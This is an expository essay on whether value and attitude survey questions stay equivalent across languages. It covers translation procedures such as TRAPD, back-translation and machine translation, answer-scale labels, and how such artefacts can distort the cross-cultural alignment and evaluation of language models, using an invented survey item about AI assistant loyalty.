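# Whether value and attitude questions mean the same thing across languages

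## What makes a value question equivalent across languages

Researchers who compare values across countries usually write a question in one language, translate it into the others, and treat differences in the answers as differences in what people believe. This is sound only if all versions of the question measure the same thing in the same way, which survey researchers call equivalence. In an invented example, a polling team asks people in two countries how far they agree that "An AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer is 3.9 in Country A and 3.3 in Country B. The team would like to report that people in Country A care more about having a loyal assistant.

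Five things can produce a gap like this, alone or together. People in the two countries may really disagree. They may mean different things by loyalty, so that the two averages do not describe the same attitude. The translation may have made the statement stronger or weaker in one language. People in one country may use the answer scale differently, for instance by agreeing more readily with the statements a pollster reads out. Or the team may have reached different kinds of people. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) points out that many cross-cultural studies recruit college students and treat them as matched samples, although enrolment and the quality of teaching differ a good deal between countries. Sampling has its own methods, so from here on both samples are treated as representative of their countries.

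Researchers cannot tell from the averages which mixture produced them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the word for "loyal" in Country A is warmer than the English one and raises answers there by 0.4 points, while a habit of agreeing raises them by another 0.2. These two effects would account for the whole gap, and the two publics would agree. If the same effects had occurred in Country B instead, the averages could have been equal despite a real disagreement of 0.6 points. (If loyalty means different things in the two countries, the gap cannot be divided up this way, because the points do not measure a common quantity.) A larger sample would not help, and neither would a second survey, because bias in this sense is systematic, as He and van de Vijver stress, and would recur.

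In real surveys, a gap between countries can combine differences in how respondents understand a question with real differences between them. *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* (Behr, Braun and Dorer, 2016) describes a question about civil disobedience from the International Social Survey Programme, a cross-national survey. Support was lower in countries such as the United States and Canada than in countries such as Germany and Spain. Researchers then put the question in a web survey and asked respondents what the phrase "civil disobedience" brought to mind. Respondents in the North American group associated it more strongly with violence, so they had in effect answered a different question. The gap also reflected a real difference, since respondents in the other group trusted politicians less, which is a plausible reason to favour disobedience.

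### The terms, and an invented scale

A construct is the attitude or value that a question is meant to measure, such as trust or loyalty, which nobody can observe directly. An item is one question or statement together with its answer options. In *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, Baumgartner and Weijters divide an item into the stem, which presents the statement, and the response scale. Translators can make mistakes in either part. An instrument is the whole set of items that measures one or more constructs. The source question is the original wording, usually in English, that translators work from.

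The polling team's item is part of a three-item questionnaire, also invented, that serves as the running example. The items state that an AI assistant should be loyal to its user, keep the user's secrets and take the user's side. People answer each on a scale from 1 to 5.

Smith (2002), in *Constructing Cross-National Surveys*, explains why three measures are better than one or two. Country and language nearly always change together, so a single measure can't show whether a difference comes from the society or the wording. Two differently worded measures give a clear result if they agree, but if they disagree, there is no basis for deciding which one is off. With three, a two-to-one split at least provides some evidence. If Country A scores higher on the loyalty item but the countries tie on secrets and on taking sides, the translation of "loyal" is the most likely source of the difference.

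The wording is only a possible explanation, however, because the three invented items also differ in content. People could sensibly want an assistant that is loyal in general and still reports a crime. Smith also concedes that the method fails if the different words share the same distortion.

### Concept, item and answer scale

Researchers have not agreed on terms for equivalence. Johnson (1998), in *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research*, listed 52 terms for kinds of equivalence and sorted most of them into interpretive equivalence, which concerns shared meaning, and procedural equivalence, which concerns measures and procedures. By 2021 the count had passed 90, according to Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021) in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*. They call the lack of shared terms a serious barrier to progress.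 A researcher running a study can manage with three terms, for equivalence of the concept, the item and the answer scale, because a fault in each needs a different repair.

Equivalence of the concept means that the construct exists in both cultures and has the same meaning in each. Filial piety, the virtue of being a good son or daughter, is a standard example of partial overlap. In most cultures it includes respect, care and love for one's parents, but in China, according to He and van de Vijver, it also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility. Researchers can still compare the shared part if they state that it omits some of the Chinese concept. Loyalty may need similar care. Smith cites a 1963 study in which Frey found no word for loyalty that peasants throughout Turkey understood. The study covered one population and is more than sixty years old, but it is a reason not to assume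 that a survey question using "loyal" can be translated into every language.

An item is equivalent when people who hold the same attitude are equally likely to agree with it, whichever language they read it in. Baumgartner and Weijters describe a case in which Danes appeared far more tolerant of immigrants involved in crime than other Europeans did, until researchers noticed that the Danish word for "crime" also covered mild offences such as traffic violations. The result had looked odd because election data had led researchers to expect something different. A mistranslation that confirmed their expectations might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

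Equivalence of the answer scale means that the options stand for the same degrees of an attitude and that people choose among them in the same way. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, report that inconsistent translations of the option "fair" changed the spread of answers in surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. Answering habits can also make scales less comparable. Researchers have often observed that East Asian respondents avoid the extreme options, but when Lyberg and colleagues reviewed the matter, researchers had still not determined whether the cause was translation, habit, real cultural difference or some combination.

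A fault in the answer scale can leave some comparisons valid. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (1997), van de Vijver and Tanzer use the example of Celsius and Kelvin, which have the same unit but different zero points. Similarly, if some habit adds half a point to every answer in Country A but not in Country B, researchers cannot directly compare the two countries' averages. They can still compare the gap between young and old people in each country, because the extra half point does not change it.

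Whether a questionnaire is equivalent depends on which groups are being compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that the same questionnaire can be biased between Germans and Japanese but unbiased between Germans and Danes, so validation elsewhere is only weak evidence that it will work in a new comparison. Lyberg and colleagues report the view of the survey methodologists Mohler and Johnson that absolute equivalence is an aspiration, and that researchers should aim for comparability, a degree of overlap that they can measure.

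### Why a literal translation can fail

Translating a question as closely as possible is often the wrong way to keep it equivalent. An American question about approval of the president, translated word for word into German, becomes a question about the German president, who does not run the government. Smith recommends asking about the chancellor instead, which changes the noun but keeps the question about the head of government. Similarly, "Do you have difficulty walking several blocks?" relies on the layout of American cities, so Behr and colleagues suggest that a German version could give a distance in metres.

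A correct translation can still change the task. Van de Vijver and Tanzer repeat an example from a test that asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version correctly translated "webbed feet" with a term that means "swimming feet", which gave away the answer.

Words for values are harder to repair because there is no equivalent term to substitute, as there was with "chancellor". According to Smith, the Chinese phrases for "mental health" are closer to "spiritual health" or "psychological health", and this mismatch comes from the languages rather than from any mistake by the translator. "Loyal" could easily pose the same problem. If the nearest dictionary word in another language describes a servant's duty to a master, a literal version of the invented item would be about whether an AI assistant should be servile, and people who want an assistant on their side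 might well say no. "An AI assistant should put the interests of the person using it first" could be closer to the intended meaning. It could also be a new question, since a person can be loyal to a friend without always putting the friend first. The team has to find out from respondents whether the meaning is the same, because a dictionary can't settle it.

An instrument that researchers assemble afresh for each culture will suit each culture best, but they can't then compare its scores numerically across cultures. He and van de Vijver say that local validity and comparability can be incompatible goals. Mohler and colleagues propose a compromise in which translators keep the content similar, the format similar where the language permits, and the range of answer options and the stimulus to the respondent the same. Teams can reach such compromises through a procedure called TRAPD (Translation,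 Review, Adjudication, Pretesting and Documentation).

### Asking people about AI, and asking AI models

Value questions enter AI work in two ways, and a mistake about equivalence does different harm in each.

Companies and governments use surveys about what AI should do to inform products, company policies and national strategies, as Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*. They reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found that many framed ethical concepts using Western assumptions. Eleven of the papers had no author from the countries studied, and 38 had no feedback from participants during survey design. Some more recent studies state the limits of their evidence. *Conditional Values* (2026) covers attitudes towards AI in 24 country samples and states that its checks do not establish invariance across languages. *Beyond Killer Robots*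 (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. Its support scale, treated as a measure of one attitude, failed the statistical test for comparing averages, and the paper warns that differences between countries might partly be measurement artefacts.

If nobody gives or heeds such a warning, a language model may learn a false national difference. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with answers from the World Values Survey, which has run in more than 90 countries since 1981. They then trained the models further to bring them closer to the groups they had matched worst. This took fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and it cut one model's mismatch by 16.8%. Training of this kind does not distinguish a value from an effect of translation. If the targets included the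 Danish crime item, a model would learn a tolerance that Danes do not have. The risk is not just hypothetical for the World Values Survey, since Mohler and colleagues cite a newspaper report that many of its translated terms had different associations from the English ones.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real difference as an artefact and average it away. If the 0.6-point gap in the invented example reflected a real difference, a developer who set one default at the midpoint, 3.6, would match neither country's answers. Language models already tend to flatten opinion, even when no developer chooses to do so. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Sukiennik and colleagues on language models' tendency to pull all cultures towards a moderate global average. Models also understate disagreement within countries. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained a model on World Values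 Survey answers to predict how individual respondents would reply. Across twelve countries, the standard deviation of its predictions was half that of the real answers, and for Nigeria it was 11%.

Researchers also put value questions to models to see what values their answers express. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 language-country pairs and compared their answers with those of people in each country. Even if the translation is sound, a question that works for people may not measure the same thing in a model. *Position* (2025) raises this problem and proposes testing for it with the methods psychologists use to compare human groups.

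Suppose a model gives the loyalty item a 4 in English and a 2 in the language where "loyal" suggests a servant (these numbers are also invented). The two answers could express the same position. If so, a developer who mistakes the gap for a flaw and trains the model to answer 4 in both languages would make it more servile in the second language. But if the model's position does differ between the languages, speakers of the second language have an assistant that is less inclined to take their side, and averaging the scores to 3 would hide the difference.

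A team writes and translates the question, chooses the answer scale and checks what respondents understand while it can still change the wording. After collecting the answers, it can only separate the effects of language and country as far as the survey design allows, test the questionnaire statistically and decide which comparisons the results support. It needs those results before it builds public values into a model or judges a model's own answers.

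## Writing and translating the question

Work on equivalence begins with the source question, because translators carry its faults into every other language. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, repeat some standard advice for writing questions that will be translated: keep sentences under 16 words, repeat nouns, use active verbs, prefer specific words to general ones, and avoid metaphors and colloquialisms. For example, an invented survey item saying that an AI assistant should "take the user's side" breaks the last rule. Some English readers will picture a quarrel between the user and someone else, while others will think of support in general. A translator whose language lacks the metaphor has to choose between these two meanings.

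Simple wording helps, but it does not tell a translator what the designers wanted to measure. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in Translation*, argue that even a well-written question has no single fixed meaning, since readers interpret it from context. They want designers to write down the reading they intend. Without such a note, translators will rely on their own idea of what the question is for. Asking the designers later often fails, because items are reused from survey to survey and after a few years nobody is sure what they were supposed to mean.

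### Asking the same question, adapting it or decentering it

Most cross-national surveys use one source questionnaire, which every country translates closely. All the results come from the same questionnaire, and whatever researchers learn about it in one country (that an item confuses older people, say) is useful in the others. The drawback is that the questions are based on the concepts of one language and culture, and every translation has to work within them.

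Adapting a question means deliberately changing its content to suit a country, as when a German version asks about the chancellor instead of the president. Mohler and colleagues describe a small change to a European Social Survey item stating that employees often pretend to be sick. In one country the nearest single word for "employees" covered only people in administrative jobs, so the translators wrote "employees and workers". A questionnaire can go much further by combining shared items with items that each country writes for itself. According to Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg, multinational surveys have made little use of country-specific items because they are hard to compare.

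Decentering, which Werner and Campbell proposed in 1970, treats neither language as the original. The team paraphrases each draft question in several simple ways and removes anything specific to one culture. Translators put these paraphrases into the second language in as many ways as they can, then translate the results back into the first. The team compares the sets and picks the pair of wordings that match best, one for each questionnaire. The English question can therefore change as much as the other one. For the loyalty item, the English paraphrases might include "be loyal to", "not betray" and "put first the interests of", and the team would keep whichever had the closest equivalent in the second language, even if that meant dropping the word "loyal".

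Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg list several problems with this procedure. Werner and Campbell designed it for two languages, and it is hard to see how anyone could match paraphrases across twenty. It takes a lot of time and skilled people. It doesn't work for items that researchers want to keep unchanged so that they can compare results over time. The final wording can also sound odd. Werner and Campbell thought this unimportant, but respondents react to many small features of a questionnaire and could well react to an odd sentence. A further risk for value questions is that two wordings may match well because both are bland.

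The choice depends mostly on the subject of the question. Questions about institutions or everyday objects usually need adapting, because these differ between countries. Decentering makes most sense for a new scale in two languages, when nobody needs to compare the results with older surveys. For an attitude question for use in many countries, asking the same question is normally best, provided translators try translating it before the English wording is final.

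### "Immoral" and "fair"

All three approaches assume that some wording in the second language can carry the intended meaning. With moral vocabulary there may not be one.

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) compared the English word "immoral" with its usual Chinese translation, *bu daode*. They checked the translation more carefully than most survey teams would, consulting dictionaries, official documents on moral education and 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students who had to translate "immoral" themselves, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all chose it over a word closer to "evil".

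The researchers then asked about 600 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai for examples of what a really immoral person does. They took 26 of the most common examples and asked 480 other students to sort each one as immoral, as wrong but not best described as immoral, or as not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Western students. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of the Western students. The other Beijing students classed killing as wrong but not best described as immoral, possibly because they thought of it as a matter for the law.

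In a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. The share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated strongly with its harmfulness (0.92). Among the Chinese participants, that share correlated strongly with incivility (0.83) and only weakly with harm (0.27). But the two groups largely agreed on which acts were harmful (a correlation of 0.80). A survey would therefore have found a huge difference in values if it asked how immoral these acts are, but a fairly small one if it asked how harmful they are. A team that wants to compare views about harm should ask about harm directly.

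The translation does not explain the whole difference. Students in Hong Kong read the same Chinese word as students in Beijing, but their answers lay about halfway between those of the Beijing and Western students. Hong Kong's moral education has been partly Western, and Buchtel and colleagues conclude that culture affects how people use the word, whichever language they answer in. Even with the best available translation, a question could therefore mean different things to two groups who share a written language.

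Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral or uncultured acts. Of the Americans who listed immoral acts, 82% mentioned killing. Only one Chinese participant did, and the most frequent Chinese answers were being loud, littering and spitting. In Chinese, 12 of the 20 most common "immoral" acts were also among the 20 most common "uncultured" acts, compared with two in American English. Dranseika and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the Chinese words for "unethical" and "illegal", and concluded that neither is an adequate translation of "immoral". The American participants were online workers, while those in China and Lithuania came mainly from universities, but differences in age or education are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

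"Fair" is also awkward because English uses it for several ideas. German has *gerecht*, which is closer to "just", and has also borrowed *fair* from English. A translator of the statement "AI systems should treat people fairly" has to decide whether it is about justice, equal treatment or keeping to the rules, and translators in different countries may decide differently without noticing that they made a choice. The designers can prevent this by naming the sense they want, such as by asking whether an AI system should give rich and poor users the same quality of advice. This narrows the question, but respondents in every country will be answering the same one.

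### The new Human Values Scale

The European Social Survey recently rewrote one of its best-known instruments, the Human Values Scale, and translation shaped much of the work. Shalom Schwartz developed the scale, in which respondents read descriptions of a series of people and rate how much each person is like them. The survey had used a 21-item version since its first round and introduced a 20-item version for Round 12, in 2025 and 2026. By then, Schwartz had refined his theory, and the survey was moving from interviews to questionnaires that people fill in themselves, online or on paper. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version.

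The old items had two sentences each. One described a person who believes that people should do what they're told and that they should follow rules even when nobody is watching. A respondent could resemble this person in one respect but not the other, so no answer was quite right. Survey researchers call such items double-barrelled. The new item reads "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations." It is easier to answer and translate, but it leaves out obedience to other people, so the revision changed what the item measures. All the new items have a single sentence except the one on traditions, which has a second sentence explaining that these may be cultural, family or religious.

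The old scale also had a male and a female version, and the interviewer chose between them. A paper questionnaire would have had to include both, and neither suited non-binary respondents. The new items all use "this person" and "they", but most of the survey's other languages have no "they" of this kind. Some have gender-neutral alternatives that are hard to read or that many people do not accept. The team decided that where nothing better was available, the pronoun should follow the grammatical gender of the word for "person". In French this gives *la personne* and then *elle*, which also means "she". This is normal French, since *la personne* can be a man, and a clumsy neutral form might have distracted everyone. But *elle* is not quite equivalent to the English "they", and only interviews or survey data can show whether French men find it slightly harder to see themselves in the description.

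Before the wording was final, translators tried it out in German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian, a practice called advance translation. Researchers use it because, in their experience, many faults in a source question become visible only when somebody tries to translate it, even if experienced cross-cultural researchers have already read it. In 1998 Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg doubted that the practice would catch on without evidence to justify the extra cost, but the European Social Survey now does it systematically. Sommer and colleagues do not report which wordings the five trial translations changed, so their account is more useful for organising an advance translation than for judging how much one achieves. National teams also commented on the items, a pilot survey ran in Bulgaria and Ireland, and cognitive interviews in three languages led to further changes.

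Translators then received the items with annotations. For the item "It is important to this person to develop their own opinions", the notes explain that "develop" means building up independently, that "opinions" means views, and that "their" is singular. The translators had to use the notes to understand the item, but translate only the item. If one country had translated the explanation instead, its respondents would have read a longer and more explicit question than everyone else.

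Researchers cannot directly compare scores from the new scale with those from the survey's eleven rounds on the old one. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of the values to stay much the same, but say this will remain unverified until the new data come in.

### TRAPD step by step

The European Social Survey used TRAPD for the final translations. In this procedure, two translators first translate the source questionnaire independently and note anything doubtful. *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* (Zavala-Rojas, Behr and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual recommendation that at least one of them should be a trained translator or linguist, while the other may be a social scientist. If money or time is short, an experienced team can split the questionnaire, and Mohler and colleagues suggest alternating pages between the translators so that each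 sees every topic. Someone then has to check that the parts are consistent, because one translator may have asked about a person's "job" and the other about their "profession".

At the review meeting, the translators, a reviewer and people who know the survey go through the two drafts question by question. They may take one version, combine the two or write a new one. Mohler and colleagues advise telling everyone in advance that most drafts will change, and warn that people who take criticism badly make poor review team members. Reading the questions aloud helps the team notice wording that looks right on paper but is too formal for an interview. One European Social Survey translation used the equivalent of "phytotherapy" for "herbal remedies". An independent assessor marked this as correct, although most respondents probably would not have understood it.

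An adjudicator, who in many projects is also the reviewer, settles whatever the meeting left open and decides whether the translation is ready for pretesting. In the pretest, members of the public answer the questions and sometimes explain how they understood them. The adjudicator then approves the final wording.

Documentation, the D in TRAPD, happens throughout the translation process. Behr and Zabal (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, divide it into three parts: what the translators were given, who translated and how, and the results, including rejected versions and why they were rejected. They note that published studies often leave out how the translation was made. This omission matters most when a result looks odd. If the Danish team that used a broad word for "crime" had recorded its doubts, an analyst could have found the explanation in a few minutes.

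Two translators and a meeting cost more than one translator, but translation is a very small part of a survey's budget. Mohler and colleagues point out that someone normally has to check a single translator's work anyway. A translator working alone also has nobody to point out a regional usage or a personal reading of the English.

Countries that share a language have the extra step of comparing their translations. Two teams working separately can produce quite different questionnaires in German or Russian simply because there are many ways to translate a sentence. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) recommend keeping differences that reflect different institutions or usage (a car has a "boot" in Britain and a "trunk" in America) and removing the rest. Each country usually completes its own translation and review first. The teams then exchange versions and meet, agree on common wording where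 they can and record why they kept any difference. They should do this before the pretest, so that the pretest covers the agreed wording. A majority vote is a poor way to decide, since a country that really needs a different word should have it.

Another method is to start from a single version and let each country propose the changes it needs. When a language is spoken in many countries, as Russian is, two of the countries can agree on a master translation that avoids local expressions, and the others use it as one of their two drafts. Harkness and colleagues caution that the same words may not mean the same thing, even within one language, and the Hong Kong students are an example.

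### The loyalty item in review

Suppose the polling team takes its English loyalty item, "An AI assistant should be loyal to the person using it," through these steps for Country B. The example is invented, including the language, so English glosses stand in for the translated words.

The professional translator uses the dictionary word for "loyal", which people in Country B associate with a servant's duty to a master. The social scientist writes "An AI assistant should stand by the person using it." At the review meeting, the professional translator objects that standing by someone means helping them in hard times, and that this wording is very close to the scale's third item, about taking the user's side. If two of the three items sound alike, people will give them similar answers, and the scale will look more coherent in Country B than it is. The social scientist replies that the dictionary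 word would turn the item into a question about obedience.

The reviewer proposes "should not betray the person using it". Both translators think the meaning is close, but they find the statement too easy to agree with. Hardly anyone favours betrayal, so the average in Country B would go up for reasons unrelated to its values.

Nobody at the meeting can settle this, because the source questionnaire has no note on what "loyal" means. The reviewer writes to the designers, who answer that they meant an assistant that does not put anyone else's interests, including those of the company that made it, ahead of the user's. They add this to the source questionnaire as an annotation, which the translators for Country A also receive. The adjudicator chooses "An AI assistant should stand faithfully by the person using it", because "faithfully" restores the idea of not changing sides without suggesting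 a servant. The adjudicator records the rejected wordings and leaves two things to be checked in the pretest, whether respondents still think of an obedient machine and whether they can tell this item from the one about taking sides.

The designers' answer also raises a problem with the English, because it mentions the company behind the assistant, which few English-speaking respondents are likely to think of when they read "loyal". An advance translation would probably have revealed this while the source question could still be changed. By this stage the designers may already have used the question.

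### Back-translation

A team that relied on back-translation would probably have made the opposite choice between these wordings. In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original translates the translation back into the source language, and the researchers compare the result with the source question. The word associated with servants is the dictionary equivalent of "loyal", so it would come back as "loyal" and pass, while "stand faithfully by" would come back as something else and look like a mistake.

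Real mistranslations can pass back-translation in the same way. In the Swedish test question about the bird, a competent translator would have turned "swimming feet" back into "webbed feet". *Bu daode* comes back as "immoral", so although Buchtel and colleagues used back-translation, together with discussion, to prepare their materials, it could not have shown them that the two words cover such different acts. Back-translation tests whether two translators regard two expressions as counterparts, and they can be right about that even if respondents understand the expressions differently. It may also encourage bad translations. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg suggest that using it as a check could contribute to the habit of copying English words and sentence structure into other languages, since a literal version is the easiest to turn back into the original.

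Survey methodologists have mostly given up back translation for these reasons, and Mohler and colleagues say it is out of line with current translation research, but health researchers still use it. Duc, Dila and colleagues (2025), in *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research*, asked a panel of experts to rate and revise a list of recommended steps over three rounds. The final list has 27 items. The panel gave an average rating of 4.53 out of 5 to choosing suitable back translators, preferably two who have no access to the original, and 4.42 to having them work independently.

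There is a reasonable case for their view. A researcher in charge of a study in fifteen languages cannot read most of them, and a back-translation can reveal a missing "not", a skipped sentence or a misunderstanding. The checklist also asks for two independent forward translations, a discussion of the differences and a pretest, so a team that followed it would be doing most of TRAPD anyway. But the ratings are based on agreement among 24 experts, out of 563 whom Duc and colleagues had originally identified, and are not a test of whether back-translation leads to better data. It seems sensible to use back-translation as an inexpensive check for gross errors. If it finds none, that should not count as evidence of equivalence, and if it suggests an error, the team should discuss it with the translators before anyone changes the wording.

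### Machine translation and language models

Until recently, guidelines advised against machine translation for questionnaires. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues tested whether a machine could replace one of the two translators in TRAPD. They had 40 questions (268 text segments) from the European Social Survey and the European Values Study translated from English into German and Russian. Each language had three teams, each made up of a professional translator, a social scientist and a reviewer. In one team, the translator and the social scientist each wrote a draft. In the other two, the social scientist instead corrected a machine translation, which is called post-editing. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation, while light post-editing only makes the text accurate and understandable.

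After each team held its review meeting, two trained coders counted the errors left in the texts without knowing which team had produced each one.

| Drafts that went into the review | Errors in German | Errors in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Two human translations | 36 | 44 |
| One human, one machine translation with full post-editing | 43 | 37 |
| One human, one machine translation with light post-editing | 79 | 41 |

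Most of the errors were mild, such as the all-human German version's use of only the masculine word for "citizen". One serious error was in the German version with light post-editing, which used *ethnisch* ("ethnic") in a way that some respondents would find hard to understand. Only the count of 79 errors differed significantly from the all-human team's count in the same language. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues describe the difference as an increase of about two units, too small to rule out the method. But their statistic is a ratio, and 79 errors are more than twice as many as 36.

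Two other features of the results call for some caution. The machine-assisted versions had more errors in survey-specific language, with 15 in each German version against 1 in the all-human version, and 11 and 9 in the Russian versions against 4. Each figure in the table also comes from a single team of three people, so a careless team's errors could be mistaken for an effect of the machine, and a very good team could hide such an effect. The researchers' follow-up work suggests that the German team with 79 errors had held a less extensive review discussion. Overall, the experiment supports using a fully post-edited machine draft alongside a human one, at least between English and German or Russian. It provides little evidence about languages with less training text. It also stopped before the pretest, where a real project would have caught more of the errors.

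Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, translated 26 survey items from English into German entirely with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using five different prompts. They compared the results with a version that two human translators and a reviewer had agreed on. They measured similarity, so the study has no error count to compare with the table. The model came closest to the human version when the prompt included four items from earlier surveys with their German translations.

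Human readers still found many errors in the model's translation. It gave job titles only in the masculine form, translated "junior level non-manual" into a phrase that is not really German, kept English word order in instructions to interviewers, and mistranslated an intensifier in the answer options. Five German speakers who knew survey translation then chose between the human and machine versions of each item without knowing which was which. They judged the machine's version better for five of the 26 items and unanimously preferred the human version for five others. Their agreement was low (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Sorato and Zavala-Rojas interpret the disagreement as a sign that most of the machine's translations were close to human quality, but it also means that five people are a rather weak test.

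Some differences between translations may just be a matter of taste. Two acceptable translations of a questionnaire can differ on most items. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a machine translation into Spanish differed from the official one on 55 of 62 items. This is one more reason to hold a review meeting, where people have to explain why they prefer a wording.

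*Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire* (2025) tests ChatGPT-4 against the older method of translating forward and then backward. It reports that a preference for the human version disappeared after face validation, a check on whether a questionnaire makes sense to the people who read it. The study concludes that ChatGPT-4 can replace forward and backward translation if humans check the result and pretest it before clinical use.

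A model can also help before translation begins. Metheney and Yehle gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 282 English survey questions and asked for up to five aspects of each that would be difficult to translate, either in general, into Spanish for Spain or into Mandarin for mainland China. They deliberately wrote faults into some questions, such as the ambiguous "peers" in "How many peers do you have at work?" The models gave useful warnings about vague concepts, sensitive subjects, levels of formality and things that do not exist in the other country. A model asked for difficulties will tend to list some whether or not they are serious, so translators still have to sort the list. But the method is very cheap, and a team that cannot afford five trial translations could use it as a form of advance translation.

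These systems are old by the standards of late 2026, and current models probably make fewer language errors. But better German would not have solved the problem in the loyalty example, because the designers had never said what they meant and no translator, human or machine, could have known. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues warn that fluent machine output can hide errors, and they recommend training the people who correct it.

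AI researchers already use machine translation for surveys of the public. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, translated its survey materials automatically, with special instructions on grammatical gender for Spanish, French and Hindi. In a separate request, a model translated the text back into English without access to the original, and one author reviewed the back-translation. The study also asked participants to rate the quality of the translation and compared their ratings with those from the English version. These ratings are useful for finding sentences that sound wrong, but participants who never saw the English question cannot tell whether the translation changed its meaning. This process may be good enough for factual questions or instructions. For a value question like the one on loyalty, the team would still need at least one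 translator and a reviewer who know both languages, and a pretest in which respondents explain what they understood.

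## Answer scales and habits of answering

Once a team has a good translation of the loyalty statement, it still has to translate "strongly agree". Questionnaires usually use the same few labels for every item, so a mismatch in the labels affects all the answers, whereas a mistranslated statement affects only the answers to that statement. Respondents also have habits, such as agreeing with whatever they read, and these can differ between countries even when the labels match.

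### How strong the labels are

Researchers can measure how strong an answer label is by asking people to place it on a scale from 0 (total disagreement) to 20 (total agreement). *Methods for Assessing and Calibrating Response Scales Across Countries and Languages* (Smith 2004) reports such ratings from 117 people in the United States, 221 in Germany and 405 in Japan. Americans placed "agree" at 16.1 on average, while Germans placed its usual translation, *stimme zu*, at about 17.5. The other German figures below come from *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales* (Mohler, Smith and Harkness 1998), which covers the same American and German interviews.

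| English label | Average rating | German label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 18.8 | *Stimme voll und ganz zu* | 19.9 |
| Agree | 16.1 | *Stimme zu* | 17.5 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 9.9 | *Stimme weder zu noch lehne ab* | 9.8 |
| Disagree | 3.5 | *Lehne ab* | 2.4 |
| Strongly disagree | 1.5 | *Lehne stark ab* | 1.2 |

(Mohler and colleagues print a mean of 19.05 for *stimme zu*. That can't be right, because they also give a median of 18, and on a scale that ends at 20 the mean could then be 19 at most.)

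A German who ticks *stimme zu* may therefore be expressing more agreement than an American who ticks "agree". But respondents rated the labels on an answer scale too, and Mohler and colleagues leave open whether the German words are stronger or Germans give more extreme ratings. Japanese respondents placed the strongest labels farther from the ends of the scale than Americans did. This could likewise mean that the Japanese labels are weaker, or that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of any scale. The labels were also harder to translate into Japanese. Two translators working separately on about fifty phrases produced the same wording for only one.

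The steps between labels are unequal too. For Americans, the distance from "neither" to "agree" is more than twice the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree", yet analysts normally score the options 1 to 5 as if the steps were equal. When Smith rescored 34 survey items using the measured strengths of the labels, the correlations between the items hardly changed. Equal scoring therefore probably does little harm to studies of correlations within one country, but this result doesn't show that it is safe for comparing averages between countries.

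A label's familiarity may matter more than its strength. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner tested this in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*. In Dutch, *volledig eens* ("completely agree") is both stronger and more familiar than *sterk eens* ("strongly agree"). Across several studies, people chose the more familiar labels more often, whereas an aversion to strong labels would have led them to choose *volledig eens* less often. A French team that translates "strongly agree" literally as *fortement d'accord*, rather than as the idiomatic *tout à fait d'accord*, could therefore get fewer answers at the end of its scale and conclude that the French hold milder views. Weijters and colleagues suggest comparing candidate labels by their number of search engine hits, which costs almost nothing. For six Dutch labels, these counts agreed closely with people's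 ratings of familiarity.

The meaning of a label also depends on the options around it. "Very happy" means more at the top of a list than below "completely happy", as DeJonge, Veenhoven and Arends (2015) point out in *'Very Happy' Is Not Always Equally Happy*. They describe a gap in life satisfaction between Australia, which scored 78 out of 100, and New Zealand, which scored 70. Australians had answered on a scale from 0 to 10, while New Zealanders had chosen among four labels. Analysts converted the labels into evenly spaced scores, which gave people who were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied only 33. When analysts raised this score to 50 and adjusted the others to match, New Zealand rose to 77. That figure may not be right, because they had expected the two countries to be alike and chose the new scores with that in mind. But the choice of scores was enough to create or remove a difference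 between two countries, even though no translation was needed.

Replacing words with numbers does not avoid the problem. DeJonge and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated success on an eleven-point scale. Only 13% chose the lower part of the scale when the numbers ran from −5 to +5, compared with 34% when they ran from 0 to 10.

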